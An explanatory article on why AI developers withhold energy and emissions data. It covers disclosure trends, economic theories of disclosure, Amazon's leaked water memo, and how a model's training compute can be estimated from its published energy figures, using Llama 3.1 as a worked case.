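# Competitive and security reasons AI developers withhold environmental data

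## What do AI developers publish about energy and emissions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Generating the electricity they use usually emits greenhouse gases, as does making the computers and constructing the buildings. Some AI developers publish yearly totals for their energy use and emissions. Few publish anything about a particular model, and the reason they most often give is that competitors could learn something from the figures. How much a competitor could learn depends heavily on what a figure covers, which can range from one chatbot answer to a company's total for the year.

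### The basic terms

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the learned numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and a long answer takes more inference than a short one because it contains more tokens. Both training and inference run on accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for itself.

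Cooling and power conversion use some of a data centre's electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, a job that uses 100 megawatt-hours in the computers uses 120 in total. Readers need to know whether an energy figure includes this overhead.

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own sources, such as gas turbines that it runs. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, which for a data centre is mostly electricity. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from the manufacture of chips to employees' flights. The boundaries between scopes matter more for AI than for most industries, because several leading developers rent their computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, among others. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) point out in *AI giants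 are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* that the two companies could choose to count the related emissions as Scope 3. A developer that did so could report small Scope 1 and 2 totals while running some of the largest computing jobs in the world.

Companies calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based total uses the mix of power stations on the local grid. The market-based total first subtracts the clean power the company has under contract, so it can be near zero even for a data centre on a grid that burns a lot of gas. Only the location-based total stays roughly proportional to the electricity the company used.

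### Four kinds of figure

The broadest kind of figure is a company's total for a year. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that emissions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own AI models, rose 45% in 2025. *Meta Rethinks Its 2030 Net-Zero Goal as AI Data Centers Push Emissions* (Faisal, 2026) gives the total as 11.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent on Meta's net count and 21.7 million, nearly twice as much, on the location-based count. Much of the increase came from construction rather than from running models, with emissions from the goods and services that Meta bought rising 36%. A total like this also covers everything else the company does, including running social networks that would need data centres even without chatbots.

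Microsoft's latest environmental report now gives power and water metrics for individual data centre locations, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who compares these reports, called the change "a significant improvement in transparency". However, these figures don't show what the computers at each site were doing. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a data centre is running AI or streaming video.

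In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) collected the published figures they could find for the energy used to pre-train individual models. Pre-training is the long first stage of training. The figures ranged from 0.8 megawatt-hours for a tiny version of the research model OLMo to 3,500 megawatt-hours for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Some developers also report emissions from training. Meta gave 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, and Google gave about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma family. Energy use can't be converted to emissions at a fixed rate, because a megawatt-hour produces far more emissions on a coal-heavy grid than on a hydroelectric one.

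The Llama 3 figure comes from an earlier year, but it equals roughly one part in 1,900 of Meta's location-based total for 2025. Nobody could identify a training run of that size from the company's yearly total.

The smallest unit for which energy use is reported is a single prompt or token. Luccioni and her co-authors list the GPU energy for 1,000 queries, which ranges from 0.06 watt-hours for bert-tiny, a very small language model, to over 3,426 for Command-R Plus, a large one. The larger figure is about 3.4 watt-hours per query, excluding cooling and the other parts of the computer. Researchers can produce such figures without the developer's help if the developer has released the model's weights (its parameters, as a file that anyone can download and run). For a closed model, they depend on the company to publish data, as Google has done in a per-prompt study of its Gemini assistant.

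### How disclosure has changed

AI developers used to publish more about individual models than they do now, although they did not publish much even at the peak. To measure the trend, Luccioni and colleagues sorted 754 models by what their developers had released. The models came from the research group Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models and covered 2010 to the first quarter of 2025. A model counted as "direct disclosure" if its developer reported energy use or emissions, and as "indirect disclosure" if the developer released only the training compute or the model's weights, from which outsiders could make an estimate. The remaining models had neither.

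From 2010 to 2018, no developer in the dataset disclosed anything directly, and only 17% of models came with enough information for an indirect estimate. Training runs were small then, and few people were asking about their environmental impact. Disclosure improved from 2019, after researchers began to publish estimates of that impact and more developers released their models' weights. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's notable models. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT with very little information about how it had trained the underlying model or how large that model was. Luccioni and her co-authors suggest that the launch may have helped start the decline in disclosure that followed, as models turned from research into commercial products. By early 2025, most notable models were again in the no-disclosure category.

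If anything, the 10% figure overstates disclosure, because the direct category counts a developer's own estimate the same as a measurement. Such an estimate might multiply the chips' rated power by their running time and apply a national average for carbon intensity.

Counting models also gives an obscure model the same weight as a popular one, so the same paper also measured disclosure by use. Software developers use the OpenRouter platform to send requests to many companies' models, and OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. In May 2025, 84% of its token use went to models with no disclosure, 14% to models with indirect disclosure and 2% to models with direct disclosure. Of the twenty most-used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had directly published environmental data, while two DeepSeek models and one Mistral model had indirect disclosure. These figures cover only OpenRouter's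 traffic. Including people who use ChatGPT's own app, which runs on a closed model, would probably raise the undisclosed share.

The secrecy argument starts from the indirect category. If an outsider can estimate a model's energy use from its training compute, a rival can in principle reverse the calculation and estimate the compute from the energy use. A developer that wants to keep its compute secret therefore has at least a coherent reason to withhold its energy figures too.

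The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency. Nine of the current indicators concern compute, including energy use and environmental impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40. Training compute was among the subjects on which the thirteen companies were most opaque, along with training data and how people use the models after release. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This wide range suggests that market pressure does not force every company to be secretive, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies were consistently more open than those that serve consumers.

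Some of the fall from 58 to 40 may be due to changes in the index, because the 2025 edition rewrote many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These changes do not explain the drop in disclosure by AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. In 2024 the company disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute for its main model, between 570 and 760 megawatt-hours of energy, and between 2 and 300 tonnes of emissions. The emissions range is much wider than the energy range, presumably because emissions depend heavily on the source of the electricity and the accounting method. In 2025 the company disclosed no figures for compute, energy or emissions, though it was still one of the three most open companies in the index.

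### The position in late 2026

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all report their emissions every year. Together they hold roughly two thirds of the data-centre power capacity in a ranking of fifteen companies by the financial firm Jefferies, so their practices largely set the industry's. No common standard, and in many respects no law, governs what they disclose about AI's footprint. Axios found the reports hard to compare. Amazon does not report how much electricity it consumes. Google publishes no companywide figure for water efficiency, saying a global average would mask its attention to local conditions. Only Meta counts the water that power stations use to generate its electricity, which de Vries-Gao calculates was about 24 times what its data centres used directly. On transparency alone, he ranks Meta first, Google and Microsoft about level behind it, and Amazon last.

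Eric Masanet, who studies data centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace in November 2026 that there was no separate line for AI in "most or any" of the industry's reports. The reported totals are rising steeply, and the companies attribute much of the rise to AI, but readers cannot calculate how much without separate figures for the rest of the business.

In August 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public, Raimonde and Maxwell found that neither company had disclosed its emissions, issued a sustainability report or pledged to reach net zero. Anthropic said it was measuring its companywide footprint with Watershed, a carbon accounting firm, and OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data centre partners, in both cases ahead of a California reporting deadline in November. The companies do face some real difficulties. Accountants have not agreed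 how to allocate the emissions from training a model or manufacturing the hardware, and a company measuring its emissions for the first time has a lot to work out.

By early December, OpenAI had filed its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions with California's regulators, but a spokesperson then declined to share the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026), which summarises a WIRED story. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *OpenAI碳排放遭联合国人权投诉 AI巨头责任边界成焦点* (2026), expects the California data to become public in early February.

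The filing may contain less than its title suggests. If OpenAI has counted its rented computing as Scope 3, the filing will omit most of the emissions from training and running its models. Mirza (2026), in *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision*, explains that an appeals court has halted California's plan to require Scope 3 reports. Some of the missing electricity would still appear in the reports of the companies that own the buildings. Microsoft and the data centre operator Vantage both publish figures, but it is hard to estimate one tenant's share from a total for all tenants.

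Anthropic is also saying little about the climate impact of the gas it is relying on to power its coming data centres, according to Worland (2026) in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO*.

Outsiders have begun to fill the gap with their own estimates. In December 2026 the legal charity ClientEarth and the Dutch group Leitmotiv complained to the United Nations Human Rights Council about OpenAI's emissions, which they put at more than 127 million tons by 2030, counting data centre electricity, construction and components such as GPUs. That total has been reported as more than Norway and Ireland emit together in a year, but Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) states that it covers the whole period from 2026 to 2030, an average of about 25 million tons a year. The estimate leaves out the private gas plants that a growing number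 of data centres are building for themselves, so the true figure could be higher. The complaint also asks the UN's experts to clarify what information OpenAI has to share with the public, according to Woollacott's *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

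## What reasons do developers give, and does their conduct fit?

OpenAI gave the best-known explanation for secrecy in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, training data or training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without explaining which reason applied to which item. It planned to give more technical details to selected third parties, who would advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

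OpenAI's list of withheld items doesn't name energy or emissions, but it ends with "or similar", which could cover them. An energy figure would also have given readers clues about some of the listed items. The same report has a graph of the model's prediction error falling as training compute grows, on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1. The graph shows that OpenAI predicted the result from models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute, but not how many FLOP the 1 stands for. Even a rough figure for the training run's energy would have let readers roughly estimate that number. The graph also shows that OpenAI knew its training compute, so difficulty measuring it doesn't explain why OpenAI left the number out.

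### Statements about energy

When reporters have asked about energy, developers have mostly declined to answer, without mentioning competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google provided no internal figures for the energy they use to train and run their models, according to Axios' *AI's climate impact is still a black box*. Anthropic instead pointed to a blog post by Andrew Masley, a former physics instructor, who calculates that avoiding one transatlantic flight does far more for the climate than sending a few million fewer prompts. He argues that the footprint is small, which doesn't explain why the figures would need to be secret. Developers also refused requests from MIT Technology Review that year.

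Google changed course in August 2025 and published the energy that a median Gemini text prompt uses. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) presented the figures as a remedy for the shortage of thorough data on inference. Google also hoped that other developers would adopt consistent methods, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025). But Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who co-wrote the post, declined to give the total number of prompts. A year earlier, after Google's environmental report linked a 13% rise in data-centre emissions to the "AI transition", Dean had complained to Fortune (2024) that people's reading of the company totals gave AI more than its fair share of the blame. Publishing separate figures for AI would have been the obvious way to prove this.

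Developers' statements in 2026 are mostly about methods. Anthropic and OpenAI spoke about their preparations for California's deadline. Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its environmental footprint, preferably under a single standard.

Developers have cited competition mainly as a reason for withholding size, hardware and compute. The claim that it also explains why they withhold energy data comes largely from observers. TechRadar's *Why don’t AI companies talk about energy usage?* suggests that energy data could reveal a model's size, architecture or efficiency, and gives two other reasons, technical difficulty and "the optics". Boris Gamazaychikov, a co-author of the survey of 754 models, told Axios that companies were reluctant to share things "in this competitive dynamic" and because they were public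 companies. Both accounts are plausible, but neither rests on a developer's own explanation.

### Why silence ought to be expensive

So much silence looks odd in light of economic theory. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies with good news will publish it, and that outsiders will therefore treat silence as bad news. Suppose investors would value a company's environmental record at anything from 0 to 100 if they could see it, with every value equally likely, and each company knows its own value. If no company publishes, investors will assume the average, 50, so companies above 50 gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies then falls to 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company valued at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

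Unravelling requires that publishing have no downside for the company. Outsiders must also know that the company has the figure, trust it once they see it, and care enough to think less of companies that withhold theirs. Most explanations for AI developers' silence imply that one of these conditions isn't met.

Robert Verrecchia dropped the first assumption in 1983 by giving disclosure a cost. This is usually interpreted as a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers when rivals use what it discloses. Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* that managers in this model choose a threshold, publish information above it and withhold the rest. Suppose publishing costs 20 in the example above. A company worth 60 still publishes, because it keeps 40. A company worth 30 would keep only 10, so it stays silent and investors price it at 20, the average of a silent group that runs from 0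 to 40. A company worth exactly 40 gets 20 either way, so the threshold is 40. If the cost rises to 40, the threshold rises to 80, and a company worth 70 stays silent even though it is well above average. At a cost of 50 or more, no company has a reason to publish.

Silence is therefore weaker evidence of a bad record when a company would lose a lot by disclosing. The same companies would stay silent whether each stood to lose 20 because a rival would copy its methods or because residents would block its next data centre, so counting silent companies can't distinguish a competitive motive from a reputational one. Telling them apart requires evidence about which figures the companies withhold.

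In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Richarson (2001) describes Verrecchia's 1990 result that the disclosure threshold falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise figure does a company more harm. Emissions figures for AI models are still imprecise. If the result carries over, a common standard that made them more precise would make withholding them more harmful to developers, even if no law required anyone to use it.

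In 1985, Ronald Dye dropped a different condition, that every company has the figure. If one company in nine doesn't have it, and outsiders can't tell which, companies with poor figures can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that have none. In the example, with publication free again, all companies below 25 now stay silent, instead of only those at 0.

A bad environmental record explains why the worst companies say nothing, but it doesn't by itself explain why better ones are silent too. For the better companies to stay silent, publishing must have some disadvantage, or outsiders must be uncertain or uninterested.

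The main explanations make different predictions about what companies will do:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Competition | Companies withhold the figures that would teach rivals most, and relax once the underlying facts are public |
| Reputation | Companies publish figures that look good and withhold those that look bad, including ones of no use to a rival |
| Difficulty of measurement | Companies publish simple figures such as total electricity and leave out those that need disputed methods |
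| Rented hardware | Companies that own their data centres publish, and their tenants don't |
| No demand from investors | Companies publish little unless a law or another audience pushes them |

### What companies choose to publish

Competition best explains what developers do with training figures. Google has published emissions for its Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download, so it evidently knows how to measure a training run, but it gave Axios nothing on the closed Gemini models. A rival that can download Gemma already knows its size and has less to learn from its emissions. Concern for reputation could produce the same pattern, because the Gemma models are small and Gemini's total would presumably look much worse. However, Meta published a figure about nine times Gemma's for Llama 3, another family with public weights. That fits competition better than reputation, although Meta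 had some protection from criticism because, as Axios noted, it also claims that its net-zero policies leave it with effectively no carbon impact.

AI21 Labs' conduct also roughly fits the competitive explanation. It stopped disclosing compute, energy and emissions in the same year, which makes sense if it had decided that the energy figure revealed its compute, but equally if nobody had time to compile the figures.

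DeepSeek and Mistral published no energy figures for their popular models that had only indirect disclosure in 2025, even though they had already revealed much of what such figures could expose. Competition therefore can't be the whole reason, though it might still matter to a developer that wanted to hide how efficiently it used its chips.

Energy per prompt is a more demanding test because it directly affects what a company pays to serve its users. If competition were decisive, developers should guard this figure closely. But Google published it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given an average for ChatGPT two months earlier. In Verrecchia's model, a company publishes despite the proprietary cost if its figure is good enough, so these releases show that the cost isn't prohibitive when the figure is favorable, not that it is zero.

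Google's choice to report a median also limited what the public could learn. The Decoder called Google's comparison of a prompt with less than nine seconds of television "classic PR", because it drew attention away from the billions of prompts that people send. A median is the middle value, so a minority of very heavy prompts doesn't affect it. If nine prompts in ten used 0.24 watt-hours and the tenth used 24, the median would still be 0.24 but the mean would be about 2.6. Calculating total energy use from the number of prompts requires the mean. In *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, Joshi accepts that Google drew a clear boundary around what it counted, including idle machines and cooling. He objects that companies starting from no disclosure can choose exactly which number to release and win praise for it.

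Google could have either a competitive or an environmental motive for withholding Gemini's prompt count. The count would help the public work out Gemini's total energy use, and OpenAI could use it to see how heavily people use a competing product. Companies ordinarily withhold such figures, and Google's refusal would need no environmental explanation if it had never published the median energy use per prompt.

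Companywide efficiency figures give clearer evidence. Amazon, which does not disclose its electricity consumption, reports the strongest water efficiency of the four largest technology companies. Google and Meta report the strongest energy efficiency. Alex de Vries-Gao used Google's own data to estimate the water-efficiency figure that Google leaves out, and told Axios that Google would rank last. If an outsider can estimate the figure from Google's published data, omitting it hides very little from rivals, but it does keep an unflattering number out of the report. Google's point about local conditions is fair, since a litre of water matters more in a desert than in a wet region, but it is a reason to publish local figures alongside the average.

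### Amazon's internal memo

The motives in all of these cases are inferred from behaviour, but one leaked document records what employees wrote to each other about their motives. *Amazon strategised about keeping water use secret* (2025), by the investigative journalism organisation SourceMaterial, describes a memo that circulated inside Amazon in 2022, a month before its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), promised to return more water than it uses by 2030.

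The memo projected that the data centres would use 7.7 billion gallons of water a year by 2030, and set out a plan to cut this to 4.9 billion through efficiency. These figures covered only the water used directly. The memo calculated that adding the water power stations use to generate the data centres' electricity would double the size and budget of the campaign. It rejected this option, noting that there was "no focus from customers or media" on that water. SourceMaterial also reports that the memo cited "reputational risk" in choosing the smaller figure.

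They then considered whether to publish any volumes. They called publication "a one-way door" that Amazon should go through only if the lack of data undermined the programme or regulators required the figures. They knew that withholding the data was risky too, and drafted the headlines they feared, including "Amazon hides its water consumption behind AWS". The campaign left out the rest of Amazon, which withdrew about 10.5 billion gallons in total in 2021, and they advised against releasing data about the wider company. It also left out indirect use, which made up roughly 90% of Amazon's water footprint, much of it for growing cotton and vegetables.

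Amazon spokeswoman Margaret Callahan called the memo "obsolete", said it misrepresented the company's current strategy, and described the memo's models as preliminary and unvetted. She pointed out that other companies also leave out the water used to generate their electricity, and that AWS had cut its water use per kilowatt by 40% since 2021. She declined to say which parts of the memo were obsolete or to supply other figures.

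The memo is the strongest evidence of motive on this subject. In the passages that SourceMaterial quotes, the authors discuss headlines, customers, budgets and regulators, but never mention what rivals might learn. Callahan's reply doesn't mention rivals either, although competition would have been a respectable excuse. The authors' reasoning also closely follows the theory, in which unravelling fails when nobody asks for the information. They thought Amazon could safely stay silent about the water used to generate its electricity because nobody was asking about it.

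The memo is limited evidence about AI. It was written just before ChatGPT came out, and it concerns water use at a cloud business that hosts every kind of computing. A rival could learn very little about an AI model from a yearly water total, so competition was never a likely reason for hiding it. The memo shows that a large company withheld environmental figures to protect its reputation, but it can't show why OpenAI or Google withholds figures for the energy used in a training run.

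Amazon now has to worry more about public opinion. By May 2026 roughly 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, according to a Gallup poll that Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026) cites. In June Amazon announced that it was 75% of the way to its water goal and that its data centres were seven times more water-efficient than the industry average. Amazon had calculated that average itself by converting a result from an academic study, rather than using an industry benchmark. Hurst said that month that it was "incredibly important that we are transparent", but in July de Vries-Gao again ranked Amazon last of the four for transparency. Hurst's support for a common standard could still be sincere, because a company that fears it cannot take back a disclosure has less to lose if its competitors have to disclose too.

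### Measurement, renting and investors

The closest OpenAI and Anthropic came to giving a reason in 2026 was the difficulty of measurement. That reason is partly sound, because there is no agreed method for allocating emissions. Total electricity use is much easier to measure. Barnaby Lynch of Watershed, the firm helping Anthropic measure its footprint, told Marketplace that the work starts with a company's flight records and energy bills. Disputes over method can excuse a missing emissions figure for one model, but they don't excuse Amazon's failure to publish its total electricity use.

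A company's ability to measure also depends on whom it hires. As California's deadline approached, Anthropic recruited a sustainability specialist from Salesforce and advertised for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting, while OpenAI advertised for a head of environmental and social reporting. Before then, one or both companies may have lacked a reliable companywide figure, as in Dye's model. If so, it was mainly because nobody had required one.

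Renting explains part of the pattern in company totals, since the four companies that report every year own many of their data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent. A tenant may not even receive the electricity bill. But Google and Meta own data centres and still don't report AI separately from the rest of their business. Outsiders can also estimate emissions for companies that rent. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) used Anthropic's compute commitments to estimate that the company could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. Developers that let the size of such deals become public are not closely guarding their total capacity.

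Investors have largely stopped asking about emissions. Funds with an environmental or social focus attracted about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025, according to Raimonde and Maxwell. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in 2026 without addressing emissions in its prospectus, and the omission doesn't seem to have hurt its share sale. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company has to discuss a risk when neither the rules nor its shareholders require it. However, about a quarter of Big Tech shareholders recently voted for better climate disclosure, and European investors still ask about emissions.

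Weak demand from investors is a good explanation for why a company about to sell shares has no sustainability report. The timing also fits, since money for sustainable funds was near its peak in 2021, a year before direct disclosure of models' environmental data peaked. But ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022, so commercial rivalry grew as investors' interest faded, and the two effects are hard to separate. Investors' indifference also can't explain why Amazon's staff worried about headlines or why Google did a per-prompt study in 2025, since both companies had the public in mind.

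### Training figures for closed models

Concern for reputation explains the missing water and efficiency figures better than competition does, but the reasons OpenAI gave in 2023 are credible for model size and compute. Competition, reputation and weak demand could each explain why a developer would withhold the energy used to train a leading closed model. The figure would reveal compute to competitors, its size could harm the developer's reputation, and few investors would reward its publication. No internal document comparable to Amazon's has come out about such a figure.

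Trade secrets lose value in a fast-moving industry, so a developer that withheld figures only for fear of rivals should become willing to publish them for its old models. Yet in April 2025, two years after GPT-4's release, Stanford's yearly AI Index still gave an estimate of 5,184 tons for the emissions from training it, according to Axios. OpenAI's silence counts somewhat against a purely competitive motive. The company could answer that an old figure would help rivals improve their guesses about newer models, or that it had no reason to go back and calculate one.

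OpenAI's refusal to share its California emissions reports suggests something similar. The state may publish them within about two months, so refusing would protect any commercial secret in them only briefly. But OpenAI could also just be cautious because it is preparing to sell shares, and the reports cover the whole company rather than a single model. Developers have a competitive reason to withhold a training run's energy use only to the extent that rivals can estimate its FLOP from the megawatt-hours.

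## Does the energy of a training run reveal its compute?

A rival can attempt that estimate with a short formula. Chip makers publish each accelerator's peak speed and its power rating, and dividing the first by the second gives the most operations the chip can do per joule of energy. Multiplying by the energy that reached the chips gives the operations they would have done at full speed. Training runs fall well short of full speed, so the last step is to multiply by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved:

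training compute = (energy ÷ PUE) × (peak FLOP per second ÷ watts per accelerator) × utilisation

Dividing the energy by power usage effectiveness (PUE) removes the share used for cooling and power conversion. The energy must be in joules, and one megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules. Researchers usually calculate in the other direction, from computing time to energy. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, multiplies GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) by average power and PUE to get energy, then multiplies by the grid's carbon intensity to get emissions.

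### Finding the inputs

A chip's peak speed is easy to look up, but it depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists the H100, the most common training chip of 2023 and 2024, at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit one. At 700 watts, that is 1.41 or 2.83 trillion operations per joule. The figure for the older A100 is about 0.78 trillion. A rival who knew neither the chip nor the format could misjudge a training run's compute by a factor of 3.6, though the date of the run usually narrows down the chip.

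*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated training emissions for thousands of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. At the same compute and grid carbon intensity, training on H100-generation chips produced about 56% lower emissions than training on A100-generation chips. The chips' data sheets imply a gap of about 45%.

Power per chip is harder to estimate, because developers don't all measure the same equipment. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, analysed power readings from servers that each hold eight H100s. NVIDIA rates such a server at 10.2 kilowatts, but the training job that used the most power averaged 7.8. That is about 970 watts per chip, including the server's other processors, memory and fans. If a developer metered whole servers and a rival divided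 the reported energy by the chip's rated 700 watts, the rival would overestimate the compute by about 39%. If the rival used the server's full rating instead, it would underestimate the compute by about 24%.

The same amount of computing work can also take different amounts of energy. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton reports from a talk by Newkirk that spreading a job over more servers finished it sooner but used more energy.

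Developers of closed models rarely publish their utilisation, so outsiders have to use values from open ones. Meta achieved 38–43% on its largest Llama 3 model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for an earlier Meta model, LLaMA 65B, from its published training speed. A rival developer can make a better estimate because it knows what utilisation its own engineers achieve on similar chips. Google could therefore infer more about an OpenAI model from the same energy figure than a journalist could.

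### A case where the answer is known

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, to check the formula. The *Llama 3.1 8B* model card (the fact sheet that accompanies a model) covers all three Llama 3.1 sizes. For the 405B model, it lists 30.84 million H100-hours at 700 watts per chip and location-based emissions of 8,930 tonnes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

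Multiplying the hours by 700 watts gives about 21,600 megawatt-hours, or 7.8 × 10¹³ joules. This covers only the chips, so no overhead needs to be subtracted. At 1.41 trillion FLOP per joule, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the estimate is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 16% too high.

A chip utilization of 35% gives exactly the right compute figure. Meta's figure of 38–43% is probably higher because it covers only the time when training was running. Useful training took up a little over 90% of the elapsed time, and Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period.

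This test is easier than it would be with a metered figure. Newkirk and colleagues note that Meta estimates its footprint from the chips' rated power and the GPU-hours, so dividing the energy figure by the same rating recovers the hours.

Now suppose that Meta had published only the 8,930 tonnes. A rival would have to guess the grid's carbon intensity as well as the utilisation. Assuming H100s working in BF16, and ignoring overhead for the moment, plausible guesses give these results:

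| Grid intensity (kg per kWh) | Implied energy (MWh) | Compute at 30% utilisation (FLOP) | Compute at 45% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29,800 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.5 | 17,900 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

The highest estimate is 2.5 times the lowest, and the true value lies between them. Even the lowest is well above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A rival who wanted a single number could use the world average of 0.445 kilograms, as Wang and colleagues do when they don't know where a model was trained. With 40% utilisation, that gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only 7% too high.

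Some of that accuracy is luck, because Meta's tonnage works out at 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of chip energy, which is close to the world average. A run on Norwegian hydropower or Polish coal would have been far from it. Letting PUE vary between 1.1 and 1.3 as well would widen the range from a factor of 2.5 to about 3. Outsiders can't easily tell how much overhead Meta counted. In the model card, Meta describes the power figure as adjusted for overhead, but the Hugging Face user mrchrisadams (2024) pointed out in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint* that the card's methodology link led to a paper that appeared to be about Google. For Llama 2, the previous generation, Meta had left out cooling, networking and everything in the server except the GPUs.

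The market-based emissions figure cannot be used to estimate compute. After subtracting its clean power, Meta reports zero tonnes for all three Llama 3.1 models, even though the 405B model took 21 times as many GPU-hours as the smallest, the 8B model. A developer could therefore publish this figure without revealing its compute, but readers would learn equally little about its electricity use.

### How well the formula works elsewhere

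AI21 Labs' 2024 figures of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and 570 to 760 megawatt-hours provide another test. If the company used A100s, a rival assuming 30–45% utilisation would have estimated between 4.8 × 10²³ and 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP from the energy use, which includes the right answer. If the rival had wrongly assumed H100s, even its lowest estimate would have been 45% too high.

AI21's emissions range would have helped a rival much less. A rival who started from the lower end, 2 tonnes, and assumed typical grid emissions would have concluded that the run used 4 to 7 megawatt-hours, about a hundredth of the true amount.

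The standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matching Meta's figure. The multiplier isn't exact, and Wang and colleagues put it between 5 and 8. Utilisation can also vary a lot within one family of models.

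Meta trained the two smaller models on about 15 trillion tokens each. The standard compute estimate and their GPU-hours imply an overall utilisation of about 25% for the 70B model and only 14% for the 8B model. Some of those hours may have gone to work other than the main training run. Whatever the reason, a rival who calibrated the formula on the 405B model and applied it to the energy used to train the 8B model would have overestimated its compute by a factor of 2.5.

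Wang and colleagues tested the relationship on a larger scale by comparing their estimates, many of which started from compute, with the emissions that developers had disclosed for 292 models. After they trimmed the most extreme errors, the median error was 32%. 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed value, and still only 82% were within a factor of three. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, 8% below Meta's figure, but only 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, for which Meta disclosed 1,900.

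These results probably overstate how well a rival could estimate a closed model's compute. Open developers often reveal their chips or their location, which reduces the guesswork, and some of the disclosed figures come from much the same formula as the estimates. Still, an error of a factor of two or three is small compared with the differences between models. Even among the three Llama 3.1 models, the largest used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest.

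### From compute to model size

A rival who knows a model's compute might try to work out how many parameters it has. The six-operations rule isn't enough for this, because a small model trained on a lot of text can take the same compute as a large model trained on less. The usual shortcut is to assume that the developer chose the most efficient balance between model size and amount of training text.

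In 2022 Google's DeepMind popularised a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter with its Chinchilla model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Chinchilla as having 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion training tokens, for 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute in FLOP equals 120 times the square of the parameter count. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives about 560 billion parameters, 39% above the true 405 billion.

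Meta's own experiments to find the best ratio gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens at this compute, or about 41 tokens per parameter, so Meta hadn't trained the model inefficiently. The ideal ratio evidently varies with a developer's data and methods. Meta also found that at large scale, moderate departures from the ideal made little difference to performance, so developers can choose a different model size for other reasons.

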